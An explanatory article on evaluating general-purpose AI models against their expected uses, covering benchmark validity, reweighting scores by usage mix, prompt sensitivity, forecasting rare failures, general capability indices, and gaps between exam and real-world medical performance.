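# Evaluating general-purpose AI models against their expected uses

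## What does it mean to evaluate a model against its expected uses?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many distinct tasks competently and that companies can build into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Developers test such models before release, often by giving them fixed sets of tasks and scoring the answers. Customers and regulators use the results to judge what a model is fit for and how much harm it could do. Evaluating a model against its expected uses means designing those tests to resemble the conditions in which people will later use it, including the tasks, users, instructions, tools and safeguards. An expected use is one that the developer plans, considers or has reason to foresee.

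The conditions in which a model is tested can differ a lot from those in which it is used. A model that does well on medical exam questions may later be used in a product where a parent describes a child's symptoms badly and leaves out the important one. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts, warns that current evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. In the EU, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to matching the expected "use context" when they test for the most serious risks.

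### One model, many products

The difference between a model and an AI system matters here, although people often use the terms loosely. For present-day neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Similarly, under recital 97 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*), a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission explains that an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, typically counts as a system for this reason.

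Suppose three companies license the same model. The first builds a chat assistant by putting the model in a chat window with a short set of standing instructions about tone and forbidden topics. The second builds a coding agent by giving the model access to a programmer's files and a command line, along with scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, call tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The agent may work for hours without a person reading each step. The third builds a medical triage tool that sorts callers by urgency, draws on a hospital's guidelines and shows its suggestion to a nurse. All three products use the same model parameters, but they fail in very different ways.

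Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous throughout. A Chinese court had to draw that boundary in a case about the app AlienChat. It convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material and placed the fault with them, not with the underlying model, because components they had added elicited the material. The EU Code's glossary, also in *AI Act Documents*, uses "model" more broadly than Sun and colleagues do, so that one model may have many versions, including versions with access to different tools. A "model evaluation" under the Code can therefore include parts that would count as part of the system under a stricter definition. Evaluation against expected uses depends on this broader usage, since it usually means testing a model with some parts of a future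 product attached.

### The parts of a use context

A use context is the full set of conditions in which a model works. The usual test, however, is a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric that a research community adopts to compare methods. The table compares the invented triage tool with a typical question-and-answer benchmark.

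| Part of the use context | In the triage tool | In a typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and inputs | Incomplete descriptions that change as the caller talks | Fixed: complete questions, usually with one right answer |
| Users | Patients, parents, nurses | Left out: nobody interacts with the model |
| Instructions | The hospital's own standing instructions | Fixed: the evaluator's wording |
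| Tools | Patient records, local guidelines | Usually left out |
| Computing budget | An answer within seconds, at a bearable cost | Fixed: whatever the evaluator allows |
| Safeguards | Filters, and a rule that doubtful cases go to a nurse | Usually left out |
| Surroundings | Staffing, workload, other software, legal duties | Left out |
| Outcomes that matter | Urgent patients get care in time | Replaced by the share of right answers |

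Some benchmarks cover more than this. Agent benchmarks supply tools and let the model act over many steps, but the evaluator still has to choose particular tools and scaffolding, and a product's builder may choose others. Guidance for such tests has developed separately. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, excludes agent evaluations from its best-practice document because they raise extra questions, such as how to design the scaffolding and configure the closed environment in which the agent runs. It also excludes adversarial testing of safeguards.

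The last row of the table is easy to overlook because a percentage looks like an outcome. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, quoted by Raji and colleagues, noted that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat might want 99% or more. An average over both tasks would be meaningless. For the triage tool, even 99% could be too low if the errors involved heart attacks, but tolerable if the errors sent mild cases to a nurse.

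### Four kinds of validity

Validity means that a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends stating the conclusion first and deciding whether it concerns a criterion (roughly, something that can be measured directly) or a construct (an abstract quality such as reasoning ability). "The model answered 90% of these exam questions correctly" needs little support beyond the score. "The model reasons well about patients" needs much more, and "the triage tool will be safe in this hospital" needs a different kind of evidence.

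Internal validity is the degree to which a result is sound within the test itself, free of outside factors that could explain it. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such factors in nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the right answer from surface features of each question, chiefly single words and pairs of words. A classifier of this kind cannot reason about law or causation, so where it succeeds, the wording must be giving the answer away. The measure of success was Cohen's kappa:

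κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of answers the classifier gets right and Pₑ is the share it would get right by guessing. If guessing yields 50% and the classifier reaches 80%, κ is 0.6; a κ of 0 means the classifier does no better than guessing. The classifiers scored well on several benchmarks but did no better than guessing on others. Some of the 44 language models in the study did better on the questions that the classifiers had got right. Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign that these models may have used the same shortcuts, though they call the finding inconclusive.

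Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) shows how difficult this is to achieve. According to Raji and colleagues, its creators collected 30 task proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. The remaining handful of English tasks required a model to classify sentences or pairs of sentences. A high score showed that a model could do those tasks, but not that it understood language.

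This weakness is common among the 445 language model benchmarks that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of them used a contested definition of the quality they were meant to measure or didn't define it at all, and that slightly under half were published without any argument or evidence that they measured it. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless. That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, since a test may work even if its makers never explained why, but people who use a benchmark published without that explanation have no stated reason to trust it.

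Ecological validity, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) frames it, is whether the measurement setting resembles deployment. ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, fell short because its photographs tend to show the object in the centre of the frame, and ordinary pictures often do not. The dataset was also geographically skewed. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2011 version in which 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

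External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. Suppose a hospital gives a random half of its nurses access to the triage tool, and those nurses sort callers faster. The random assignment supports the conclusion that access caused the difference, but not that access would have the same effect at another hospital, or at the same hospital after the developer has replaced the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes inferring cause within a trial from generalizing beyond it, and warns that rapid changes in models make the generalization especially fragile.

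Researchers disagree about how the types of validity relate. *Measuring what Matters* treats ecological validity as one aspect of construct validity, while Raji and colleagues call construct validity an external validity issue. The useful distinction here is between realism and generalisation. Developers match a test to expected uses to make it more realistic, in the hope that results will carry over to real use. But a very realistic test in one hospital can be a poor guide to performance in another, and an artificial exam can predict real performance well, though this needs to be checked.

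### What changed with general-purpose models

For most of the history of machine learning, developers built a model for one purpose and could test it for that purpose. To build a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, for example, they train it on some past loans and then compare its predictions for other past loans with what happened. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) identifies three properties that make such an evaluation informative. The evaluation is targeted, because evaluators know from the system's objective what to measure. It is well scoped, because they know what inputs the system will receive and can cover its intended uses. It is reproducible, meaning that other evaluators with the same data and metrics can get the same result.

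Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model lacks all three. Its basic training objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, gives evaluators no target because no user wants it for its own sake. Evaluators instead turn to broad capabilities such as reasoning, whose connection with performance on specific real tasks is, in the paper's words, "often quite tenuous". The model also has no fixed scope, since it may screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. Each use brings its own risks, such as discrimination in hiring, unsuitable material in a story, invented facts in a contract and security holes in code.

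The case for the third loss is weaker as stated. An evaluator can rerun a fixed benchmark on a fixed version of a model, with the same prompts and settings, and expect much the same score. But companies adapt models after release, by further training (fine-tuning) or by writing different instructions, and behaviour can change markedly even on what looks like the same task. Two careful evaluators who make different but reasonable choices can therefore disagree, and neither may have tested the version that customers get. Shared conventions would help with part of this, but *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

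Wang and colleagues attribute all three losses to what Selbst and others earlier named the "framing trap": evaluating a technology while ignoring the people and institutions around it. They consider the trap largely unavoidable for anyone who evaluates a general-purpose model by itself, because the surroundings change with every use. Their example is California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They think developers making such an assessment can misjudge where harm arises, because much depends on how others deploy the model. They recommend that regulators generally target applications and consequences, and reserve rules based on a model's technical properties for narrow cases, such as severe and plausible risks that other rules cannot practically address.

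Evaluation against expected uses is a partial answer to this argument. A developer cannot test every use, but it can choose some that it has reason to expect, and the evaluation of each one again has a target and a scope. How much this helps depends on how well the chosen uses represent the rest.

### Where the criticism began

People were complaining that benchmarks had lost touch with practical use before the current generation of models. In the 1960s and 1970s, organisations used early computer benchmarks to decide which machines to buy. They ran sample programs on competing machines, and the US government used mock programs for core tasks such as file management. From the mid-1980s, shared tests spread in speech recognition and machine translation, and these also had practical, tightly defined tasks. Raji and colleagues contrast this tradition with ImageNet and GLUE, which researchers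 came to treat as measures of general progress in vision or language understanding.

The title of Raji and colleagues' paper refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. After walking through several rooms, he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that adding tasks will not turn a finite dataset into a test of general ability, just as adding rooms would not complete the museum. They support benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks in a stated context, and propose other methods for broader questions, including audits, systematic analysis of errors and tests that remove one component at a time. Narrow tests can also become disconnected from their purpose. Wagstaff observed in 2012 that years of competition over classifying irises and mushrooms seemed to have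 had no effect on botany or mycology.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a related criticism to safety. They proposed testing at three levels: capability, human interaction and effects on society. For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether people believe them depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output, which calls for studies of human interaction. Any wider effect on public knowledge depends on institutions such as the press and fact-checkers, so assessing it requires evidence about society at large. The team collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested capability and few addressed the other two levels.

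A test before release can reach the second level if the developer recruits people who resemble the expected users and gives them something close to the product. The third level is much harder to reach before release. Weidinger and colleagues accept that a system's effects on society may not be known until after deployment, and that until then evaluators have to rely on forecasts and experience with comparable technologies.

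## Why can a good score in one setting mislead about another?

An overall score is an average over tasks, so it depends on how much each kind of task counts. Benchmark designers set these weights when they choose the questions, but in real use the weights depend on what people ask the model to do. When the weights differ, a model's average in use can be well above or below its benchmark score, even if every benchmark result was accurate.

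### The mix of tasks

Suppose that tasks fall into a few kinds. Let sₖ be a model's average score on tasks of kind k, wₖ the share of the benchmark that such tasks make up, and uₖ their share of real use. Together the shares uₖ form the usage mix, which a developer might estimate from records of past use. With Σ meaning a sum over all kinds:

Benchmark score = Σ wₖsₖ

Reweighted score = Σ uₖsₖ

The reweighted score equals the average score users will get if the usage mix is accurate, the test covered every kind of task that occurs in use, and scores on each kind of task carry over from the test to real use.

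Suppose a company is choosing between two models for an office assistant whose customers mainly need help with writing, and it compares them on a benchmark that consists mostly of coding tasks.

| | Coding | Writing | Health advice | Score with benchmark weights | Score with usage mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark weight | 60% | 20% | 20% | | |
| Usage mix | 20% | 50% | 30% | | |
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 71 |
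| Model B | 75 | 80 | 80 | 77 | 79 |

On the benchmark, A leads 80 to 77, since 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 80. In the assistant, B leads 79 to 71, so a company that relied on the leaderboard would have chosen the weaker model for its purpose. A is better only at coding, where it leads by 15 points, while B leads by 10 in writing and by 20 in health advice. If the other uses divide evenly between writing and health advice, A leads overall only when coding is more than half of all use. If one model were better at all three, it would lead under any choice of weights.

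There is a limit to how far reweighting can move a score. The total variation distance between two mixes is the share of weight that has to move to turn one into the other, or half the sum of the absolute differences. Here coding loses 40 percentage points, writing gains 30 and health advice gains 10, so the distance is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4. Weight that moves from one kind to another changes the score by at most the gap between the model's best and worst kinds. Therefore:

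|reweighted score − benchmark score| ≤ total variation distance × (highest sₖ − lowest sₖ)

For A, the limit is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. Its score falls by 9, because most of the weight goes to writing and only some to health advice, its weakest kind. For B, the limit is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, and its score rises by 2. A general benchmark is therefore a safer guide to a model with even scores than to one with sharp strengths and weaknesses. Customers can do this calculation only if the evaluator publishes the score for each kind as well as the average.

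Published indices work in the same way. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, computes its main index as a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for 25%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. AutomationBench-AA, a test of workflows across business apps, counts for 5% of that index. The company also publishes indices for particular fields, weighted by how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. In the index for strategy and operations, AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% and coding tests do not count.

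In September 2026, revisions to Artificial Analysis's main index erased Claude Fable 5.1's lead within a week. On 3 September the software developer Willison (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis as placing GPT-6 Astra at 61, five points behind Fable 5.1. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests, dropped a science test on which models had reached the ceiling, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. Fable 5.1 still led, but after one more revision both models scored 53. The company also changed some of its grading, so the new weights alone do not explain the shift. The tied scores also do not show differences that would matter to a buyer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra scored 59% to Fable 5.1's 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a command line, whereas Fable 5.1 had led on a test of long office projects a few days earlier.

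### When scores within a kind do not carry over

Reweighting assumes that a model scores the same on users' coding tasks as on the benchmark's. But "coding" covers both short exercises and repairs to an old, badly documented program. If model A scores 90 on the exercises in the benchmark but would score 60 on the repairs that customers want, its score in the office assistant is 65, not 71. Splitting coding into narrower kinds would help, but the evaluator would then need test results and a usage share for each, and each estimate would rest on fewer examples.

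A score can also mislead when a benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks differs from the mix in real use. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that an evaluation should report how success declines as tasks get harder, because very different models can have the same average. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are hard. A model that scores 100 on the easy tasks and 60 on the hard ones averages 80, and so does a model that scores 80 on both. If nine tenths of real tasks are easy, the first model will average 96 in use and the second will still average 80.

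The field indices from Artificial Analysis rely on this assumption too. All six use AA-Briefcase, 91 tasks drawn from four business scenarios, to measure a model's ability to carry out long projects. It makes up 25% of the legal index, where it represents work such as managing cases and drafting documents. Even if the weights describe legal work well, only tests on legal projects can show whether a model that handles these business projects can also handle a lawsuit.

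### When some uses have no test

Dhar and colleagues illustrate the danger of a fixed set of tasks with a thought experiment in which three engineers design robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot excels at those two but fails at polo. The outcome is assumed rather than observed, but the same omission is easy to make with a model that people can use for almost anything.

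Suppose that 10% of what people do with the office assistant falls outside the three tested kinds of use, and that the other 90% is divided among them in the same proportions as before. Model B's tested uses contribute 0.9 × 79 = 71.1 points. The untested uses contribute between 0 and 10 points, so B's true score lies between 71.1 and 81.1. Reporting 79 assumes that B does as well on the untested uses as on the tested ones.

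Model A's range is 63.9 to 73.9, which overlaps with B's, so B is no longer certain to be better. B's 8-point lead guarantees that it is better overall only if untested uses make up less than about 7.4% of the total. These are worst cases, and a model rarely scores 0 on one kind of task while a similar model scores 100. But without evidence about the missing tasks, any narrower range depends on judgement. Repeating the existing tests would not narrow the range, because they don't cover those tasks.

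### Scores also depend on the instructions

So far each model has had one score for each kind of task. In practice the score also depends on how the evaluator puts the task to the model. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, call this the interaction protocol. It includes the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the required output format and demands on style. They define a model's capability as an average over both tasks and protocols:

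Cap(m) = E_{(x,y)∼P} E_{π∼P(π)} [ cₘ(x, y; π) ]

Here x is a question, y is its reference answer, π is a protocol, and cₘ(x, y; π) is the expected correctness of model m's answer to x under π. The two E's are averages, one over the distribution P of questions and the other over the distribution P(π) of reasonable protocols. An ordinary leaderboard averages over questions for one fixed protocol. Using the same protocol for every model makes the comparison fair, but it is little help in predicting how a model will do once a product team rewrites the instructions.

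To measure the effect, Song and colleagues gave 13 models the same multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks under several ordinary system prompts. One asked for only the letter of the answer, another for caution and checking, and another for brevity. For each model, they computed the mean score and the standard deviation across prompts, a measure of how far scores typically are from their mean. The standard deviation of the overall score ranged from 0.63 points for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 2.63 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The two models' mean scores were much closer in relative terms, at about 71 and 67.

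For most models, harmless rewording moved the overall score by only a point or two, far less than the differences between strong and weak models. But the average over three benchmarks hides some larger swings, such as a standard deviation of 11 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on MMLU-Pro. Song and colleagues recommend that companies building agents consider a model's stability before its average score, because one misformatted answer can make a long chain of steps fail. Their evidence is indirect, since they tested only multiple-choice questions. Tools and computing budgets, which they did not vary, also change results.

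Their formula is less suitable here because it averages over questions and protocols separately, as if any instruction could accompany any question. In products, particular questions come with particular instructions. Suppose a model answers 80% of health questions correctly when it may write at length and 60% when it must reply in one sentence. An equal mix of the two protocols gives 70%, but if the only health product built on the model requires one-sentence replies, its users get correct answers 60% of the time. The usage mix therefore has to count combinations of task and instructions.

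### Failures too rare to appear in a test

An average can also be accurate and still miss what matters most. Suppose a fault occurs in one use per million. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n test runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has only about a 1% chance of finding it. In 100 million uses, the fault will occur about 100 times. That doesn't matter if the fault is a clumsy sentence, but 100 dangerous drug doses are far too many. The average score would look the same in either case.

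When a test produces no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true failure rate could still be. The upper limit is usually the failure rate p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 runs without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

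The rule holds only if the test runs are a random sample of real use. Suppose health advice makes up 1% of use and all the failures occur there. A random sample of 10,000 runs contains about 100 health questions, so even if the model answers them all correctly, the sample can show only that the failure rate in health advice is below about 3%. An evaluator who expects trouble there can test many more health questions, then weight the results by each topic's share of real use to estimate the overall rate, but this helps only with failures that somebody thought to look for.

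Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from small samples. They note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will misbehave, either from the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs or by sampling many answers. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 counts as a pass in an ordinary test, but this method gives it an "elicitation probability" of 0.001.

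Most of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the far end of many distributions. They extend the line to forecast the worst query's score in a much larger set.

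In their main experiments, they generated 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler statistical model. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. These results concern the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation to measure. In a smaller and more realistic test, which counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

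Jones and colleagues also found that the combined risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

For a developer with a few thousand test queries, this method improves on counting failures, but the developer still needs to test the right uses. The largest deployment in the experiments was about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. The queries in the evaluation set and the simulated deployment also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real users ask for something different, and they point out that attackers may adapt to the model.

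### Could one general score be enough?

A good objection to much of this is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects seem unrelated. If a broad ability drives the scores, one general measure may predict performance in a new use quite well, and developers could avoid testing each use separately.

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category and not much lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

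Epoch AI uses this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Finding the values that best fit all known results at once puts models on one scale, even those never tested on the same benchmark, because the benchmarks have some models in common. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

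Ho and colleagues write that a single general score cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, but it predicts well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. They also compared it with the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the general score accounted for 85% of the variation in task length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

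Rankings for particular fields also give the objection some support. When Artificial Analysis launched its six field indices in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first in all of them and in the company's two existing indices for agents and coding, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. A buyer who wanted the best model regardless of price would have chosen Fable 5 however they weighted these indices. But the order of several lower-ranked models varied by field, and many buyers would have been choosing among those models because Fable 5 was expensive.

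A correlation of 0.68 allows many such reversals. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one pair of models in four would change order between the two benchmarks. Among models of similar strength, the share would be higher. Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend heavily on the range of models. Some benchmarks include models released years apart, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Buyers usually compare models released within months of each other, and the general score separates those models least.

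The objection also depends on why scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations, which would produce similar benchmark tables. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it also improves performance on uses that nobody tested. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Performance on a use that developers had ignored could then lag far behind.

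The same analysis found that one general component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker component distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, Epoch AI treats this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that recent Claude models kept their advantage in software, while the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question.

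Dhar and colleagues keep the idea of general ability without settling that question. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and argue that evaluators should measure it with a broad sample of tasks instead of looking for a hidden trait such as intelligence. As evidence against intelligence tests, they show that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles do not reliably get better ratings from users. But their definition requires a distribution of tasks, and they ask for a sample that is "diverse and representative". A sample meant to predict performance in use has to represent that use, so evaluators still need to know the usage mix.

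A general score is a reasonable basis for a shortlist, especially when the gaps between models are large, the intended use resembles the tested tasks and mistakes have minor consequences. It is much weaker evidence that a model is good enough. If every model scored 30 points lower on a hospital's cases than on medical exams, the two rankings would match, but all the models could still be unfit for the hospital. The equation behind the Epoch index predicts how well a model will perform on a task only if the task's difficulty and slope are known, and estimating those requires other models' results on the same task. The index can therefore help predict how a new model will do on an established test, but for an untested use it can at most suggest which model is likely to do better.

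According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the benchmarks behind the general index included almost none on cybersecurity, so the organisation added 34 before it calculated a separate score for that subject.

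## How far do test results differ from results in real use?

Researchers need results from both tests and real use to measure the gap between them, but most benchmarks supply only test results. Of the 445 language model benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query to answer a question in plain English. Under a third of the benchmark papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

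The review team, led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, began with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them further to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, a specialist answered a fixed set of questions about what its makers wanted to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions the makers drew.

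Many benchmarks mixed several kinds of task. About 41% of all benchmarks included invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe, and 28.5% used only invented tasks. About 37% used tasks that stand in for real ones, such as exam-style science questions, and 32% used partly real tasks, such as carrying out a real person's shopping request on a mock website. Scoring was often simple. Most benchmarks (81%) checked at least some answers for an exact match with a reference answer, and only 13% had people rate any.

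More than a quarter of the benchmarks used data that was easy to obtain, which can distort a test without its users noticing. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that contestants can work with on paper. A model's score on these questions would not predict how well it calculates with larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. When second reviewers coded 46 of the papers again, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024, so it misses the agent benchmarks that have appeared since. It describes how researchers build benchmarks, which isn't enough to determine whether the scores are misleading.

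### Medical exams and medical practice

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how test scores compare with performance in practice, partly because hospitals record doctors' decisions. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) used such records to check MedQA, a popular benchmark of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Researchers have studied for decades how well such exams predict the later performance of human doctors, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams work the same way for language models.

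In one study, researchers took the correct answer to each MedQA question, which was a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan included it. They then compared each model's accuracy on the exam questions with its accuracy on the matched cases, where it had no list of answers to choose from.

| Model | Correct on MedQA | Correct on hospital cases | Correct on hospital cases when the matching exam answer was right (α) |
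|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on the exam, but the drop ranged from 6 points for Llama 3 to 43 for GPT-4. As a result, GPT-4 scored higher than Llama 3 on the exam but lower on the hospital cases. Across all seven models, the correlation between the first two columns is about −0.06, so MedQA scores would not have helped a hospital choose among them. Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, though.

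The last column concerns individual questions:

α = P(correct on hospital case | correct on MedQA)

α would be close to 1 if a right answer on the exam showed that the model could apply the same knowledge to a patient. Alaa and colleagues conclude that α was little better than a model's overall accuracy on the hospital cases. That is clearly true of GPT-4, whose α was one point higher than its overall accuracy. For Biomerge, Orpomed and JSL MedLlama, the difference was 12 to 14 points, so a right exam answer was somewhat informative about how they would do on the hospital cases.

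Part of the drop occurs because a multiple-choice exam lets a model guess or rule out options. Accuracy fell for all the models when Alaa and colleagues added more options to the MedQA questions. Hospital notes also contain many more medical concepts than exam questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which makes its 28% hard to interpret. Alaa and colleagues also acknowledge that two patients with the same diagnosis may not be good matches, since one case can be much harder than the other. The experiment shows that this exam was a poor predictor of these models' performance on real records, but it did not measure effects on patients, because no doctor or patient used the answers.

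### Chatbots and the people who use them

A chatbot that can produce the right answer must also communicate it clearly to the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read scenarios about a person with symptoms, tried to name the conditions that might explain them, and chose a course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

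When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures they did no better than the people without an assigned chatbot.

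The gap was about 60 points for naming the condition and 12 for choosing what to do, partly because the models were much weaker at the second task to begin with. The loss on the first task can be large because the user has to report the symptoms that matter, the model has to name the right condition, and the user has to recognise it as the answer. In a hypothetical case where each step succeeded 70% of the time, all three would succeed in only 34% of conversations (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In the actual conversations, some participants left out important details, and others did not adopt a relevant condition that the model had mentioned.

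Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper tests: exam questions, and conversations in which a second language model played the patient. Neither predicted the problem, which matters to developers who would like to replace human participants with simulated ones.

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the comparison between people with and without them is strong. The comparison with the models alone is harder to interpret, because a model given the whole scenario receives different information from one in conversation with a user. All three models also date from 2024, and the participants were not ill. A person with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than a volunteer describes somebody else's, or might panic and describe it worse.

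Users with some medical training seem to benefit more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on diagnostic cases, half of them with a language model. Those with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were right and none without it were. The benefit was large, but the students worked on a small set of prepared cases and did not have to get the facts from a patient. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence on clinicians as "limited and mixed", with early randomised trials reaching different results.

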